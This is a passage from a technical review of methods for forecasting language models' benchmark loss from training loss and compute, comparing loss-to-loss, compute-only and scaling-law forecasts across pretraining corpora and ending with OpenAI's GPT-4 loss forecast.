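They also tried predicting error rate directly from training loss. A shifted power law worked fairly well for the average of seven tasks, but on some individual tasks it overestimated the error of weak models. The formula's predicted error has no upper limit, whereas a model that guesses can't do much worse than chance. Adding a fourth constant to cap the error seemed to help on HellaSwag and MMLU, but may have made the fit worse on other tasks.

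### Why a floor of 0.07 is hard to believe

A floor of 0.07 nats per token means that an ideal model trained on FineWeb-Edu would give each token of the correct answer a probability of 93% on average, which implies 87% for a two-token answer such as "breathing mask". But the evaluator does not show the model the answer options. A person who knew what keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system might write "a face mask" or "a respirator" instead, so an ideal model would have to spread its probability over these wordings and could not put 87% on "breathing mask".

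The curve is also oddly steep near its floor. At a training loss of 1.98, just 0.01 nats above the irreducible loss, it gives an ARC-Easy loss of 0.96. It would have to fall another 0.89 over the last 0.01 nats of training loss to reach its floor.

The small models' losses are also consistent with a much higher floor. A curve with a floor of 1.5, a K of 3.19 and a κ of 0.53 meets the published curve at both ends of the small models' range. Between those ends, the two curves differ by less than 0.06 nats, on losses of 3.7 to 5.8. At a training loss of 2.22, the new curve gives a benchmark loss of 3.03 instead of 2.91, a difference of 4%. Because the exponent changes with the floor, the published κ of 0.36 is no more certain than the published floor of 0.07. There is much stronger evidence that the curve steepens than there is for how sharply it steepens.

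Training more small models does not necessarily solve this. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same scaling law to independent samples of runs, with 128 runs at each of four model sizes in every sample. The fits agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly.

### Each corpus needs its own curve

A train-to-test curve fitted to models trained on one corpus cannot forecast the benchmark loss of models trained on another. For example, one FineWeb-Edu model has a training loss of 2.47 and a HellaSwag loss of 2.56. According to the published fits, its matched model trained on StarCoder has a lower training loss, 1.14, but a much higher HellaSwag loss, about 3.37. The FineWeb-Edu curve gives no forecast for the StarCoder model, because 1.14 is below E0 and the formula would have to raise a negative number to a fractional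 power.

This is why general train-to-test prediction requires training small models on the new corpus. The reliability of the resulting curve depends partly on which factors besides the corpus can shift it.

### What moves the curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined this using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at various points in training. They trained Llama and Mamba models, which have quite different designs. Llama is a transformer, which predicts the next token from all the earlier tokens in its context. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a fixed-size summary of those tokens instead. They used nine sizes of each, from 59 to 420 million parameters, and three corpora: FineWeb-Edu, C4 (filtered web pages) and a version of The Pile (a mixture of many sources) without copyrighted material.

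They also evaluated published models with up to 20 billion parameters, most of them trained on The Pile. They measured every model's loss on samples from five corpora and on nine benchmarks, then fitted the train-to-test formula to 200 to 800 checkpoints per configuration.

They aimed to change one thing at a time. If the new models fell on the old curve, the change had no effect on the mapping, even if it made training faster or slower. For model size, context length and optimizer settings, they could compare their own models directly. They couldn't train every combination of corpus, tokenizer and architecture, so they compared models that differed in one of these and shared the other two. The table gives the area between the curve after each change and the baseline curve, which is for Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu. Losses are in bits per byte.

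| What changed | Settings compared | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | 0.22 |
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary of about 128,000 or 50,000 tokens | 0.01 |
| Architecture | Llama, Mamba | 0.02 |
| Model size | 59 to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 or 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, its schedule and weight decay | 0.02 |

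Changing the training corpus had more than ten times the effect of changing anything else. The exact areas mean little, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured them from 0 to 2 bits per byte, a range that includes losses no model could reach. But the result held whichever corpus's text they used for the horizontal axis, and even on benchmarks where the models did no better than chance. Mamba's accuracy on ARC-Challenge never rose above chance, but its loss there still followed a smooth curve.

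Unlike Brandfonbrener and colleagues, they used checkpoints from the middle of training. Such checkpoints would distort a curve of loss against compute, but they matter less here because both losses come from the same checkpoint. Kaplan and colleagues found that the phase of training makes no difference, which supports using these checkpoints.

### Looking at single benchmarks

The curves for the corpus, tokenizer and architecture comparisons use averages over several benchmarks, which can hide differences between those benchmarks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also published losses for individual Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters, each after about 8 billion training tokens.

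| Model | Training corpus | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.51 |

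On HellaSwag and PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the training corpus clearly matters and the architecture hardly does. Llama models trained on C4 and The Pile have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, but the C4 model is better on HellaSwag and PIQA, while the Pile model is better on ARC-Easy and MMLU. No single number for corpus quality could capture this difference, so each benchmark needs its own forecast.

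The gap on MMLU is so wide that it may be due more to the number of exam-style pages in each corpus than to knowledge.

The corpus determines the curve from training loss to benchmark loss quite reliably for some benchmarks, but on ARC-Easy the architecture can matter about as much. Llama and Mamba have the same training loss on FineWeb-Edu, but their ARC-Easy losses differ by 0.46 nats, or 8% of Llama's. That is twice the difference between the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and The Pile. It is probably not just noise in one pair of models, since a smaller pair trained on FineWeb-Edu, with about 367 million parameters each, differs by 0.36 nats in the same direction. On the other two corpora, the differences between Llama and Mamba are smaller or inconsistent.

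Mayilvahanan and colleagues report several other exceptions:

- Three published models with 1.7 billion parameters, from the creators of FineWeb, fell clearly off the curves for the same corpora. These models use one matrix both to read tokens in and to predict them, a technique called weight tying, which the other models trained for the study do not use. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but did not test it.
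- The formula fitted poorly at high losses on some datasets, mostly for models early in training. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw noisier trends at high losses too, and could not tell whether this was only noise or a failure of the power law.
- Most runs with the original Adam optimizer did not converge, so the comparison of optimizer settings covers only its variant AdamW.
- An earlier experiment by Saunshi and colleagues made a model deeper during training by building new layers from those of a smaller model. This changed how perplexity translated into accuracy.

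Models trained on The Pile fell on a slightly different curve from models trained on a copy with duplicates removed, which suggests that even small changes to a corpus matter. The study probably understates how far a corpus can move the curve, because all its corpora are mostly English text, and a corpus of pure code, such as StarCoder, would be a much bigger change.

### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

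If the corpus is the only thing that changes the curve, two models trained on the same corpus to the same loss should do equally well on every benchmark. Mayilvahanan and colleagues draw this conclusion, and Lourie and colleagues call it the perplexity-capability correspondence. In their summary, the data defines a curve of capabilities, the loss determines a model's position on it, and the scaling law determines how much compute is needed to get there. A developer comparing architectures on a fixed corpus could then ignore benchmarks and choose the one that reaches each loss with the least compute.

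Lourie and colleagues mostly assume the correspondence, but they also illustrate it. They trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, some with randomly chosen numbers of layers and attention heads, and plotted accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks against training loss. The curves differed greatly between tasks, and some did not rise steadily, but on each task, models with similar losses had similar accuracies. Models with normalization layers (which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range) in different places also shared a trend. This support is weaker for the harder tasks, because if every model is guessing, they will all have similar accuracies whether or not the correspondence holds.

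*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adds support from models with 14 to 600 million parameters, some trained on the same text several times and others on paraphrases. On each task, the results from all the runs fell on one curve when plotted against loss on held-out text. Repeating or rewording a corpus evidently changes the mapping far less than replacing it. Removing duplicates from The Pile may have had a visible effect because it changed the balance between kinds of text, whereas repeating a whole corpus keeps that balance the same.

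Other experiments contradict the correspondence. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared two transformers with about the same number of total parameters, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. One had 64 wide layers and the other had 256 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on benchmarks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied depth, but their deepest model had 24 layers, so their result may not extend to such extreme shapes.

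The most direct challenge comes from *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which changed only the optimizer. Training minimises the average loss across a corpus's many sources. Two models can have the same average loss even if one has parameters close to the best ones for every source and the other has a compromise far from all of them. Chen and colleagues argue that the first model should do better on new tasks. For an idealised case with quadratic losses, they prove that the extra loss on a new task is proportional to how widely the best parameters for different sources are spread.

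Ordinary training adds up the gradients from several batches of text and then takes one step. Nexus takes a small step after each batch on a temporary copy of the model, then gives the copy's total movement to the ordinary optimizer in place of the gradient. Each small step starts where the last one ended, which favours directions that help several batches at once.

With 3 billion parameters, the ordinary model had a pretraining loss of 1.606 and the Nexus model 1.602. Their average losses on eight benchmarks were 1.633 and 1.601. The Nexus model's accuracy was 59% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, compared with 44% for the ordinary model, but it was 3.2 points lower than the ordinary model's on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. With 1 billion parameters, the two models had the same pretraining loss to three decimal places, but the average benchmark loss was 1.786 for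 the ordinary model and 1.758 for the Nexus model.

Judging by the ordinary models at the two sizes, the small difference in pretraining loss could explain only about a tenth of Nexus's benchmark gains. From 1 to 3 billion parameters, pretraining loss fell by 0.220 nats, average benchmark loss fell by 0.153 and average accuracy rose by 15.2 points. At that rate, a drop of 0.004 in pretraining loss would lower benchmark loss by about 0.003 and raise accuracy by 0.3 points. Nexus lowered benchmark loss by 0.032 and raised accuracy by 3.2 points.

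Chen and colleagues also tried the optimizer Muon, and its results matched the correspondence. Muon lowered pretraining loss by 0.029, which predicts an accuracy gain of about 2.0 points, and the measured gain was 2.3 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had tested only common optimizer settings and had acknowledged that an unusual method might move the curve.

*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) is much weaker evidence against the correspondence. In models with 130 million parameters, the validation losses from Muon and AdamW differed by 0.017, but neither optimizer was consistently better on seven tasks, and their average accuracies were 41.7% and 42.0%. A loss difference that small would probably change accuracy by a percentage point or less, which is hard to detect when the models score close to chance on several of the tasks.

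The mapping may also differ for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test any. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites a finding that adding experts helps a model memorise facts more than it helps it reason, and evidence that knowledge questions benefit more from extra parameters and programming tasks more from extra data. If so, two models with the same training loss could have different strengths because they divided their compute differently between N and D. The train-to-test formula cannot account for this, because it gives every model with the same training loss the same benchmark loss.

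Most of these exceptions change benchmark loss less than the choice of corpus does. Nexus lowered average benchmark loss by 2%, whereas replacing FineWeb-Edu with C4 raised the average loss over five benchmarks by 18%, from 4.04 to 4.78, for the Llama model in the table. But 2% is large enough to matter when two corpora are close, and a small change in loss can come with a large change in accuracy, as on GSM8K. It is safest to use the same architecture and optimizer for the small runs on the new corpus as for the reference models, because otherwise a developer can't tell whether the corpus or the training method moved the curve.

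## Four methods compared on the benchmark loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model

Small runs on a new corpus can show how changing the corpus affects a benchmark loss, but the developer still has to extrapolate to a large model. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared four ways of extrapolating, plus one crude guess, using large models whose benchmark losses they could measure.

### The forecasting task

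FineWeb-Edu was the reference corpus, and each of the other five corpora in the training suite served in turn as the new one. Each forecast could use eight small models trained on the new corpus with various compute budgets, each model close to the best size for its budget. The target was the benchmark loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on the new corpus with 10^21 operations, about 20 times the compute of the largest of the small runs.

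The four benchmarks were HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and two parts of MMLU. MMLU-STEM covers science, engineering and mathematics, and MMLU-Humanities covers subjects such as history, law and philosophy. Each method produced 20 forecasts, one for each of the five new corpora on each of the four benchmarks.

The task description mentions four small models on the reference corpus. This is probably a slip, because both loss-to-loss methods fit their curves to eight matched pairs, which require eight reference models.

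Those methods also need an irreducible loss for the reference models, which comes from a scaling law. Kempner Institute's *loss-to-loss-notebooks* (2024), the public code and data behind the experiments, includes the stored scaling-law fits. These fits use only the sweep of small models, not the 3.3-billion-parameter models whose losses are being predicted. But the sweep has 88 models per corpus, so the estimate of the reference models' irreducible loss probably uses far more than eight runs. A developer with only eight small reference models would have a much less certain estimate.

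### How each method makes its forecast

The reference corpus is numbered 0, the new corpus 1 and the benchmark 2. L2|0 is the benchmark loss of a model trained on the reference corpus, and L2|1 is the benchmark loss of a model trained on the new corpus. E2|0 and E2|1 are the corresponding floors.

General train-to-test prediction works as follows:

1. Take the training losses L0 of the eight small reference models and the benchmark losses L2|1 of their matched models.
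2. Set E0 to the irreducible training loss from the reference corpus's scaling law, which is 1.97 for FineWeb-Edu.
3. Fit K, κ and E2|1 in the formula L2|1 = K(L0 − E0)^κ + E2|1.
4. Put the large reference model's training loss into the formula. The result is the forecast.

Test-to-test prediction has the same steps but a different input:

1. Take the benchmark losses L2|0 of the eight small reference models and L2|1 of their matched models.
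2. Set E2|0 to the floor of a scaling law fitted to the reference models' benchmark losses.
3. Fit K, κ and E2|1 in the formula L2|1 = K(L2|0 − E2|0)^κ + E2|1.
4. Put in the large reference model's benchmark loss.

In both methods, E2|1 is a free constant, as E1 was in the eight-run translation of the scaling law.

The compute-only fit ignores the reference corpus:

1. Take the compute C and the benchmark loss of each of the eight new models.
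2. Fit a curve to them. The usual choice is L2|1 = E2|1 + G/C^γ, which has three free constants: E2|1, G and γ.
3. Set C to 10^21.

The full scaling law also uses only the new corpus:

1. Take N, D and the benchmark loss of each of the eight new models.
2. Fit the five constants of the scaling law.
3. Set N to 3.3 billion and D to 50 billion.

Finally, the equal-loss baseline assumes that the corpus makes no difference:

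1. Take the benchmark loss of the large reference model.
2. Use the same number as the forecast for the new corpus.

The baseline has no constants to fit and needs no runs on the new corpus. Its error is the relative difference between the two large models' benchmark losses, so it gives a scale for judging the other methods' errors.

### A worked forecast for ProofPile 2

The published test-to-test constants for HellaSwag come from the whole suite rather than from eight runs, but the calculation is the same. For ProofPile 2, the mathematical corpus, κ is 0.74 and K is 1.60. The floors are 2.12 for FineWeb-Edu and 2.39 for ProofPile 2.

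Suppose a large FineWeb-Edu model has a HellaSwag loss of 2.42. Its reducible loss is 0.30, so the forecast for the matched ProofPile 2 model is 1.60 × 0.30^0.74 + 2.39 ≈ 3.05. The value 2.42 keeps the arithmetic simple, but the fitted FineWeb-Edu curves put the 3.3-billion-parameter model nearer 2.33, which gives a forecast of 2.89.

General train-to-test prediction should reach the same answer from training loss. On FineWeb-Edu, the reducible HellaSwag loss is 0.93(L0 − 1.97)^1.08. Substituting this into the test-to-test formula gives:

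L2|1 = 1.60 × (0.93(L0 − 1.97)^1.08)^0.74 + 2.39 = 1.52(L0 − 1.97)^0.80 + 2.39

For a training loss of 2.22, roughly what the scaling law gives for the large FineWeb-Edu model, this is again 2.89. The two methods' errors can differ only because the losses are noisy or the curves don't fit exactly.

### The errors

The table gives the relative error of each method, averaged over the five new corpora. The last column is the unweighted mean across the four benchmarks.

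| Method | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU-Humanities | MMLU-STEM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General train-to-test | 1.6% | 10.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| Test-to-test | 1.2% | 17.6% | 23.1% | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| Compute-only fit | 1.7% | 14.3% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| Full scaling law | 2.1% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Equal-loss baseline | 9.2% | 24.8% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 14.1% |

General train-to-test prediction has the lowest mean error. It beats the full scaling law on all four benchmarks and the compute-only fit on three. Test-to-test prediction is the most accurate method on HellaSwag, the only benchmark where it beats the compute-only fit.

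Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the loss-to-loss methods are usually the most accurate. One or the other has the lowest error on three of the four benchmarks, but a developer has to choose between them before seeing the result. Always choosing test-to-test would have been less accurate on average than ignoring the reference corpus and fitting a curve of loss against compute.

The lead of general train-to-test over the compute-only fit comes mostly from ARC-Easy. Without that benchmark, their mean errors would be 3.6% and 4.0%.

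On MMLU-Humanities, test-to-test prediction has an average error of 23.1% over five corpora, more than twice the error from assuming the corpora are equal. This average could come from one very bad forecast or several moderately bad ones. If four of the forecasts had been off by 2.8%, the average error for general train-to-test, the fifth would have had to be off by about 104%, meaning a forecast of roughly twice the actual loss. The two cases call for different remedies, because a single absurd forecast is easier to notice and throw out than several moderately bad ones.

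The full scaling law did better here than its failures on small models might suggest. The eight models used to fit it all have near-optimal ratios of tokens to parameters, so the fit cannot separate the effects of parameter count (N) and token count (D). But the large model has a similar ratio, about 15 tokens per parameter, and near that ratio the law can predict loss well without separating the two effects.

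The full law's five constants still make it less accurate than the compute-only fit on every benchmark. Fewer free constants might be enough. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, an article about the work of Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, reports that three of the five constants explained nearly all the variation between model families. A fit that took the other two from the reference corpus might do better, but the comparison did not include one.

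A different formula might also improve the predictions. Li and Maddison predict loss from model size, batch size and the number of weight updates, and report that their formula extrapolates more accurately than the Chinchilla formula at up to 1,000 times the compute. But every run in this suite used the same batch size, so the eight small models contain no information about its effect.

### Why benchmark noise hurts test-to-test prediction

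Benchmark loss is averaged over far fewer tokens than training loss, because only the tokens of the correct answers count. Two training runs with the same N, D and corpus would have slightly different benchmark losses by chance. An unusually hard set of questions is not a problem in itself, because all the models answer the same questions.

This noise affects only the vertical axis (the benchmark losses on the new corpus) in general train-to-test prediction, but it affects both axes in test-to-test prediction. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say this is why test-to-test does worse on the noisier benchmarks, which here are all of them except HellaSwag.

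Noise on the horizontal axis directly causes error in the forecast through the large reference model's benchmark loss. In the ProofPile 2 example, the curve has a slope of about 1.8 at a reference loss of 2.33, so an error of 0.02 nats in the reference loss causes an error of nearly 0.04 nats in the forecast.

Noise on the horizontal axis also flattens the fitted curve, because it makes the small reference models' losses look more spread out than they are. Suppose the true relation is a straight line with a slope of 1, the models' true losses have a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. Ordinary least squares would then give an average slope of about 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.01) = 0.94 in a large sample. If the large reference model's loss is 0.8 nats below the small models' average, the forecast is about 0.05 nats too high. Noise on the vertical axis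 makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it in this way.

Test-to-test prediction also has to extrapolate a long way on ARC-Easy. On the FineWeb-Edu curves, small models of near-optimal size have ARC-Easy losses from about 5.6 down to 3.65, and the large model's loss is about 2.9. The fitted curve must therefore extend beyond the small models' data by almost 40% of the data's range, compared with only about 20% when measured in training loss.

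If training loss completely determined benchmark loss, the reference model's benchmark loss would add no useful information to its training loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* supports this premise for a single source of text. It tested tasks without answer options, including GSM8K and HumanEval's programming problems, by measuring bits per byte on a reference answer. The average over these tasks also followed one curve when plotted against validation loss.

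Test-to-test nevertheless did slightly better on HellaSwag. Matched models may share a trait that training loss doesn't reflect, such as a shape that does a little better on HellaSwag than expected from its training loss. Chance would explain this equally well, since the difference between 1.2% and 1.6% adds up to only two percentage points over five forecasts.

### What the large reference run contributes

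Unlike the compute-only fit and the full scaling law, both loss-to-loss methods use the measured loss of a large reference model. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the better forecasts of these methods to this extra information, but a little algebra suggests it may add less than it seems to.

Suppose the reference models' reducible training loss is an exact power law in compute, so that L0 − E0 = G/C^γ. Substituting this into the general train-to-test formula gives:

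L2|1 = K(G/C^γ)^κ + E2|1 = KG^κ/C^(γκ) + E2|1

This is the usual compute-only formula, with the same number of free constants. Both methods would fit the same family of curves to the same eight benchmark losses, so their forecasts would be identical and the large reference run would not improve them.

The large FineWeb-Edu model helps only if its loss departs from the power law and the loss of the large model on the new corpus departs in a similar way. One plausible cause is the learning rate, which had the same peak for every model size and may have suited the largest models less well. If this raised the large FineWeb-Edu model's training loss from 2.22 to 2.25, the general train-to-test forecast in the ProofPile 2 example would rise from 2.89 to 2.94, but a compute-only forecast would stay at 2.89. The higher forecast would be closer to the actual loss if the learning rate raised the loss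 similarly on ProofPile 2.

The same argument applies to the small runs. If they use compute inefficiently, for example because their ratio of tokens to parameters varies, their losses will scatter around a curve of loss against compute. Matched models share the inefficiency, so plotting one loss against the other should show less scatter. The eight models in this experiment were all close to the best size, which is when a compute-only fit works best. General train-to-test prediction might have had a bigger lead with less carefully chosen runs.

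This could explain why the two methods have similar errors on HellaSwag and MMLU-STEM. It does not explain the gap of 4.1 points on ARC-Easy, unless the large models departed from the power law by much more there. To help settle this, one could repeat the general train-to-test forecasts with the training loss that the reference scaling law predicts for the large model, instead of the measured loss. If the errors stayed the same, the benefit would come from the small reference runs and not from the large one.

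The large run is useful to the forecaster only because someone has already done it. It takes as much compute as training the large model on the new corpus, which would give the answer directly.

### How a wrong floor changes the forecast

In the worked example, test-to-test prediction looks very sensitive to the estimated floor. Raising the FineWeb-Edu floor from 2.12 to 2.17 lowers the reducible loss from 0.30 to 0.25 and, with the other constants unchanged, lowers the forecast from 3.05 to 2.96. This 2.7% change is more than twice the method's average error on HellaSwag.

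The forecast becomes more sensitive to an error in the reference floor as the model improves, because this curve gets steeper as it nears its floor. Such an error changes the forecast by about 1.6 times as much at a reference loss of 2.42, and by about 1.8 times as much at 2.33.

But a forecaster who used a different reference floor would also refit the other constants, which removes nearly all the error. With the reference floor at 2.17, a curve with κ = 0.755, K = 1.55 and a new-corpus floor of 2.50 agrees with the original at reference losses of 2.54, 3.05 and 3.80, which cover the small models' range. At a reference loss of 2.42, the two forecasts differ by only about 0.002 nats. A moderately wrong reference floor therefore does little harm if the forecaster refits everything else. It is a problem if someone combines a new floor with old constants, or if the estimated floor is above the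 large model's actual loss, in which case the formula gives no forecast.

The floor on the new corpus is harder to estimate because it has to come from the eight runs. Suppose the fit gives a floor of 2.08 instead of 2.39, with κ at 0.60 and K at 1.94. This curve meets the original at both ends of the small models' range and differs from it by at most about 0.035 nats in between, so a little noise could hide the error. For a reference loss of 2.33, it predicts 2.84 instead of 2.89, about 2% lower.

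The gap widens further from the data. At a reference loss of 2.22, which would take roughly another 20-fold increase in compute under the published fits, the forecasts are 2.56 and 2.68. An error of 0.3 nats in the floor is tolerable at 20 times the compute of the small runs but not at 400 times. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also expect errors in the floors to be the likely cause when forecasts fail beyond the range they tested.

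These calculations also suggest that the floor does not fully explain the failure on MMLU-Humanities. The fitted curve puts the large FineWeb-Edu model about 0.30 nats above its floor on that benchmark, but only 0.21 above it on HellaSwag, where test-to-test prediction worked best. Being close to the floor ruins a forecast only if the benchmark losses are also noisy.

### Can the forecasts tell corpora apart?

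The 9.2% average difference between the large FineWeb-Edu model and the others covers very different corpora, so it doesn't show that a 1.6% error on HellaSwag is small. The next table shows forecasts made by applying the published test-to-test constants to a reference loss of 2.33. Its last column gives the relative error that the equal-loss baseline would have if these forecasts were exact.

| New corpus | κ | K | Floor | Forecast HellaSwag loss | Error of assuming 2.33 |
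|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 1.05 | 0.98 | 2.08 | 2.27 | 2.6% |
| SmolLM Corpus | 0.99 | 1.01 | 2.10 | 2.32 | 0.6% |
| SlimPajama | 0.95 | 1.11 | 2.08 | 2.33 | 0.1% |
| ProofPile 2 | 0.74 | 1.60 | 2.39 | 2.89 | 19.5% |
| StarCoder | 0.74 | 1.64 | 2.48 | 3.00 | 22.3% |

The last column averages 9.0%, close to the measured 9.2%, so the table probably shows the real differences fairly accurately. Mathematics and code account for nearly all of the average. The three corpora of mostly web text are within 3% of FineWeb-Edu, and SmolLM Corpus and SlimPajama differ from each other by less than 1%.

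The forecasts can therefore show that a model trained on code will be much worse at HellaSwag than one trained on web pages, but few developers would doubt that. They are much less useful for choosing between two web corpora, because the typical error is as large as the difference between the corpora's losses. For FineWeb, an error of 1.6% is 0.036 nats, about a fifth of the 0.19 nats of reducible loss.

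Some of the error should cancel when two new corpora are compared, because both forecasts use the same large reference model and a mistake in its loss moves them in the same direction. If the reference loss were 0.02 nats too high, the forecasts for FineWeb and SlimPajama would rise by 0.019 and 0.023, changing the difference between them by only 0.004. Errors in the two fitted curves would not cancel like this. The published averages are of the error in each loss, not in the differences between corpora, so we can't tell from them how often a forecast would pick the better of two corpora.

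In this example, extrapolation doesn't change the ranking. The same curves put the corpora in the same order at a reference loss of 2.54, near the best of the small models. A developer who only wanted to rank the corpora on HellaSwag could have compared the small models directly. Extrapolation is more useful when the size of the difference matters, such as when deciding whether a new corpus is worth its licence fee.

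On the other benchmarks, errors are larger relative to the differences between corpora. The best method's error is 25% of the equal-loss baseline's on MMLU-Humanities, 41% on ARC-Easy and 51% on MMLU-STEM. On ARC-Easy and MMLU-STEM, a developer could rely on a forecast to detect only large differences between corpora.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Each average comes from five forecasts, with one large run per corpus and no error bars. General train-to-test's average error is 1.3 points lower than the compute-only fit's, or about 27 points in total over 20 forecasts. A single forecast with an error 27 points larger would have eliminated that advantage. The forecasts are also not independent, because the same five large models are the targets for every benchmark, and two of the four benchmarks are parts of MMLU.

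The choice of small runs adds uncertainty that the averages don't measure. Choosing a different eight of the 88 models would give different constants, and some methods might be more sensitive to that choice than others. The error table also includes only one reference corpus, FineWeb-Edu. A code corpus such as StarCoder might be a worse starting point for predicting loss on everyday English.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues drew test-to-test curves for eleven benchmark losses, and the error table covers four of them. They point out that even the full set is small and contains only multiple-choice tasks.

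The models were also trained with an unusual context length of only 512 tokens. That is a few hundred words, which is short for a mathematical proof or a file of code. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that context length barely changed the curve relating training loss to test loss, but the shortest context they tried was 1,024 tokens.

Every run also used batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 520,000 tokens. At the smallest budget, a model of the best size under the fitted scaling law would have received only about 1,400 weight updates, compared with about 95,000 for the 3.3-billion-parameter model. If so few updates left the smallest models undertrained, their losses would be too high and a curve of loss against compute would be too steep. This would distort loss-to-loss prediction less, because both models in a pair would be undertrained. Better tuning might therefore remove some of its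 advantage.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to using benchmark loss as the target. They argue that loss-based prediction across corpora requires a closed set of answers and leaves open whether the loss on a task tracks the performance people care about. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and programming. The models' loss on FineWeb text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their accuracy, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

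That result doesn't contradict general train-to-test prediction, which fits a separate conversion for each new corpus and never ranks models from different corpora by their loss on general text. Patel and colleagues also report a more worrying result. The average correlation was 0.33 for rBridge, which scores how well a model predicts a stronger model's worked solution, weighting tokens more heavily if the stronger model gave them high probability. So even loss on a relevant solution may be a poor guide to which model will solve the problem.

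A combination of other statistics on worked solutions, such as how often the next token was among the model's top choices, reached a correlation of 0.81, so the models' predictions on these solutions apparently contained information that a single loss did not capture. These models differed in size, architecture and later training, so the correlations could be higher for models that differ only in their pretraining corpus. The objection is weaker for the four benchmarks in the error table, because their loss and error rate followed roughly the same curve across all six corpora.

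No independent group appears to have repeated the five-way comparison. In the closest work, Mayilvahanan and colleagues confirmed that shifted power laws fit many architectures and training settings. But they compared the losses of one model on different texts, and they warn readers not to confuse their plots with those that compare matched models. Their results support the use of shifted power laws in the forecasts but don't test the forecasts.

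Repeating the comparison would take little compute, because the data files from the Kempner Institute contain the settings and benchmark results of both the small models and the 3.3-billion-parameter ones. Using each of the six corpora in turn as the reference and predicting all eleven benchmark losses would give 330 forecasts per method instead of 20. Repeating the forecasts with many different sets of eight small runs would also provide the missing error bars.

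## Predicting test loss from compute alone: GPT-4, Llama 3 and the loss records published in 2026

In the comparison by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the compute-only fit had a mean error of 6.6% on new corpora, at about 20 times the compute of the small runs. OpenAI and Meta had already used curves of loss against compute to make forecasts for models thousands of times larger than their test runs, and both reported good results. Both companies kept the same corpus and training recipe (the architecture, the optimizer and their settings) between the small runs and the large one.

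### One curve for one way of training

The usual formula is:

L = aC^b + c

The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute C rises, and c is the irreducible loss. This is the compute-only formula from the four-way comparison, written with different letters. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes loss as a power law in compute, which is a straight line on log-log axes. Adding c makes the line flatten as loss approaches c.

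The formula works only if C also determines N and D. Suppose the corrected Chinchilla constants hold and every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. Then C = 6ND = 120N², so N and D both grow as the square root of C. The parameter term A/N^α falls as C^(−0.174) and the data term B/D^β as C^(−0.183). These exponents are so close that the sum behaves like one power law with an exponent of about −0.18.

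A developer who kept the model at one billion parameters and only added data would get a different curve:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

With N fixed, this also has the form aC^b + c and would fit the runs perfectly. But c would be 2.17 instead of 1.82, because it includes the 0.357 nats due to the model's limited size. A model of 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations, would have a loss of 2.13, but the fitted curve never goes that low at any amount of compute.

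The large model must also have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters as the small runs. Developers often train a smaller model on more data because it is cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same 1.2 × 10^22 operations give a loss of 2.16, so a curve fitted to runs at 20 tokens per parameter would predict a loss 0.026 nats too low, an error of about 8% of the reducible loss.

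The constants a, b and c depend on the recipe as well as the corpus, so a developer who changes either has to fit the curve again.

### Forecasting GPT-4's loss on private code

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase, which was a test loss because the codebase was not in the training data. It fitted L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is the training compute, to smaller models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without partial results from that run.

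Private code is useful for this because no public web page contains it, which rules out memorisation. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes quoting OpenAI staff, one of them says the codebase is still the best held-out test they have.

The technical report describes the forecast as highly accurate and plots GPT-4's loss close to the curve, but gives no numerical error. The report covers only one forecast for one model and was published by the company that made the model, so it shows that such a forecast can succeed but doesn't establish how often that happens.

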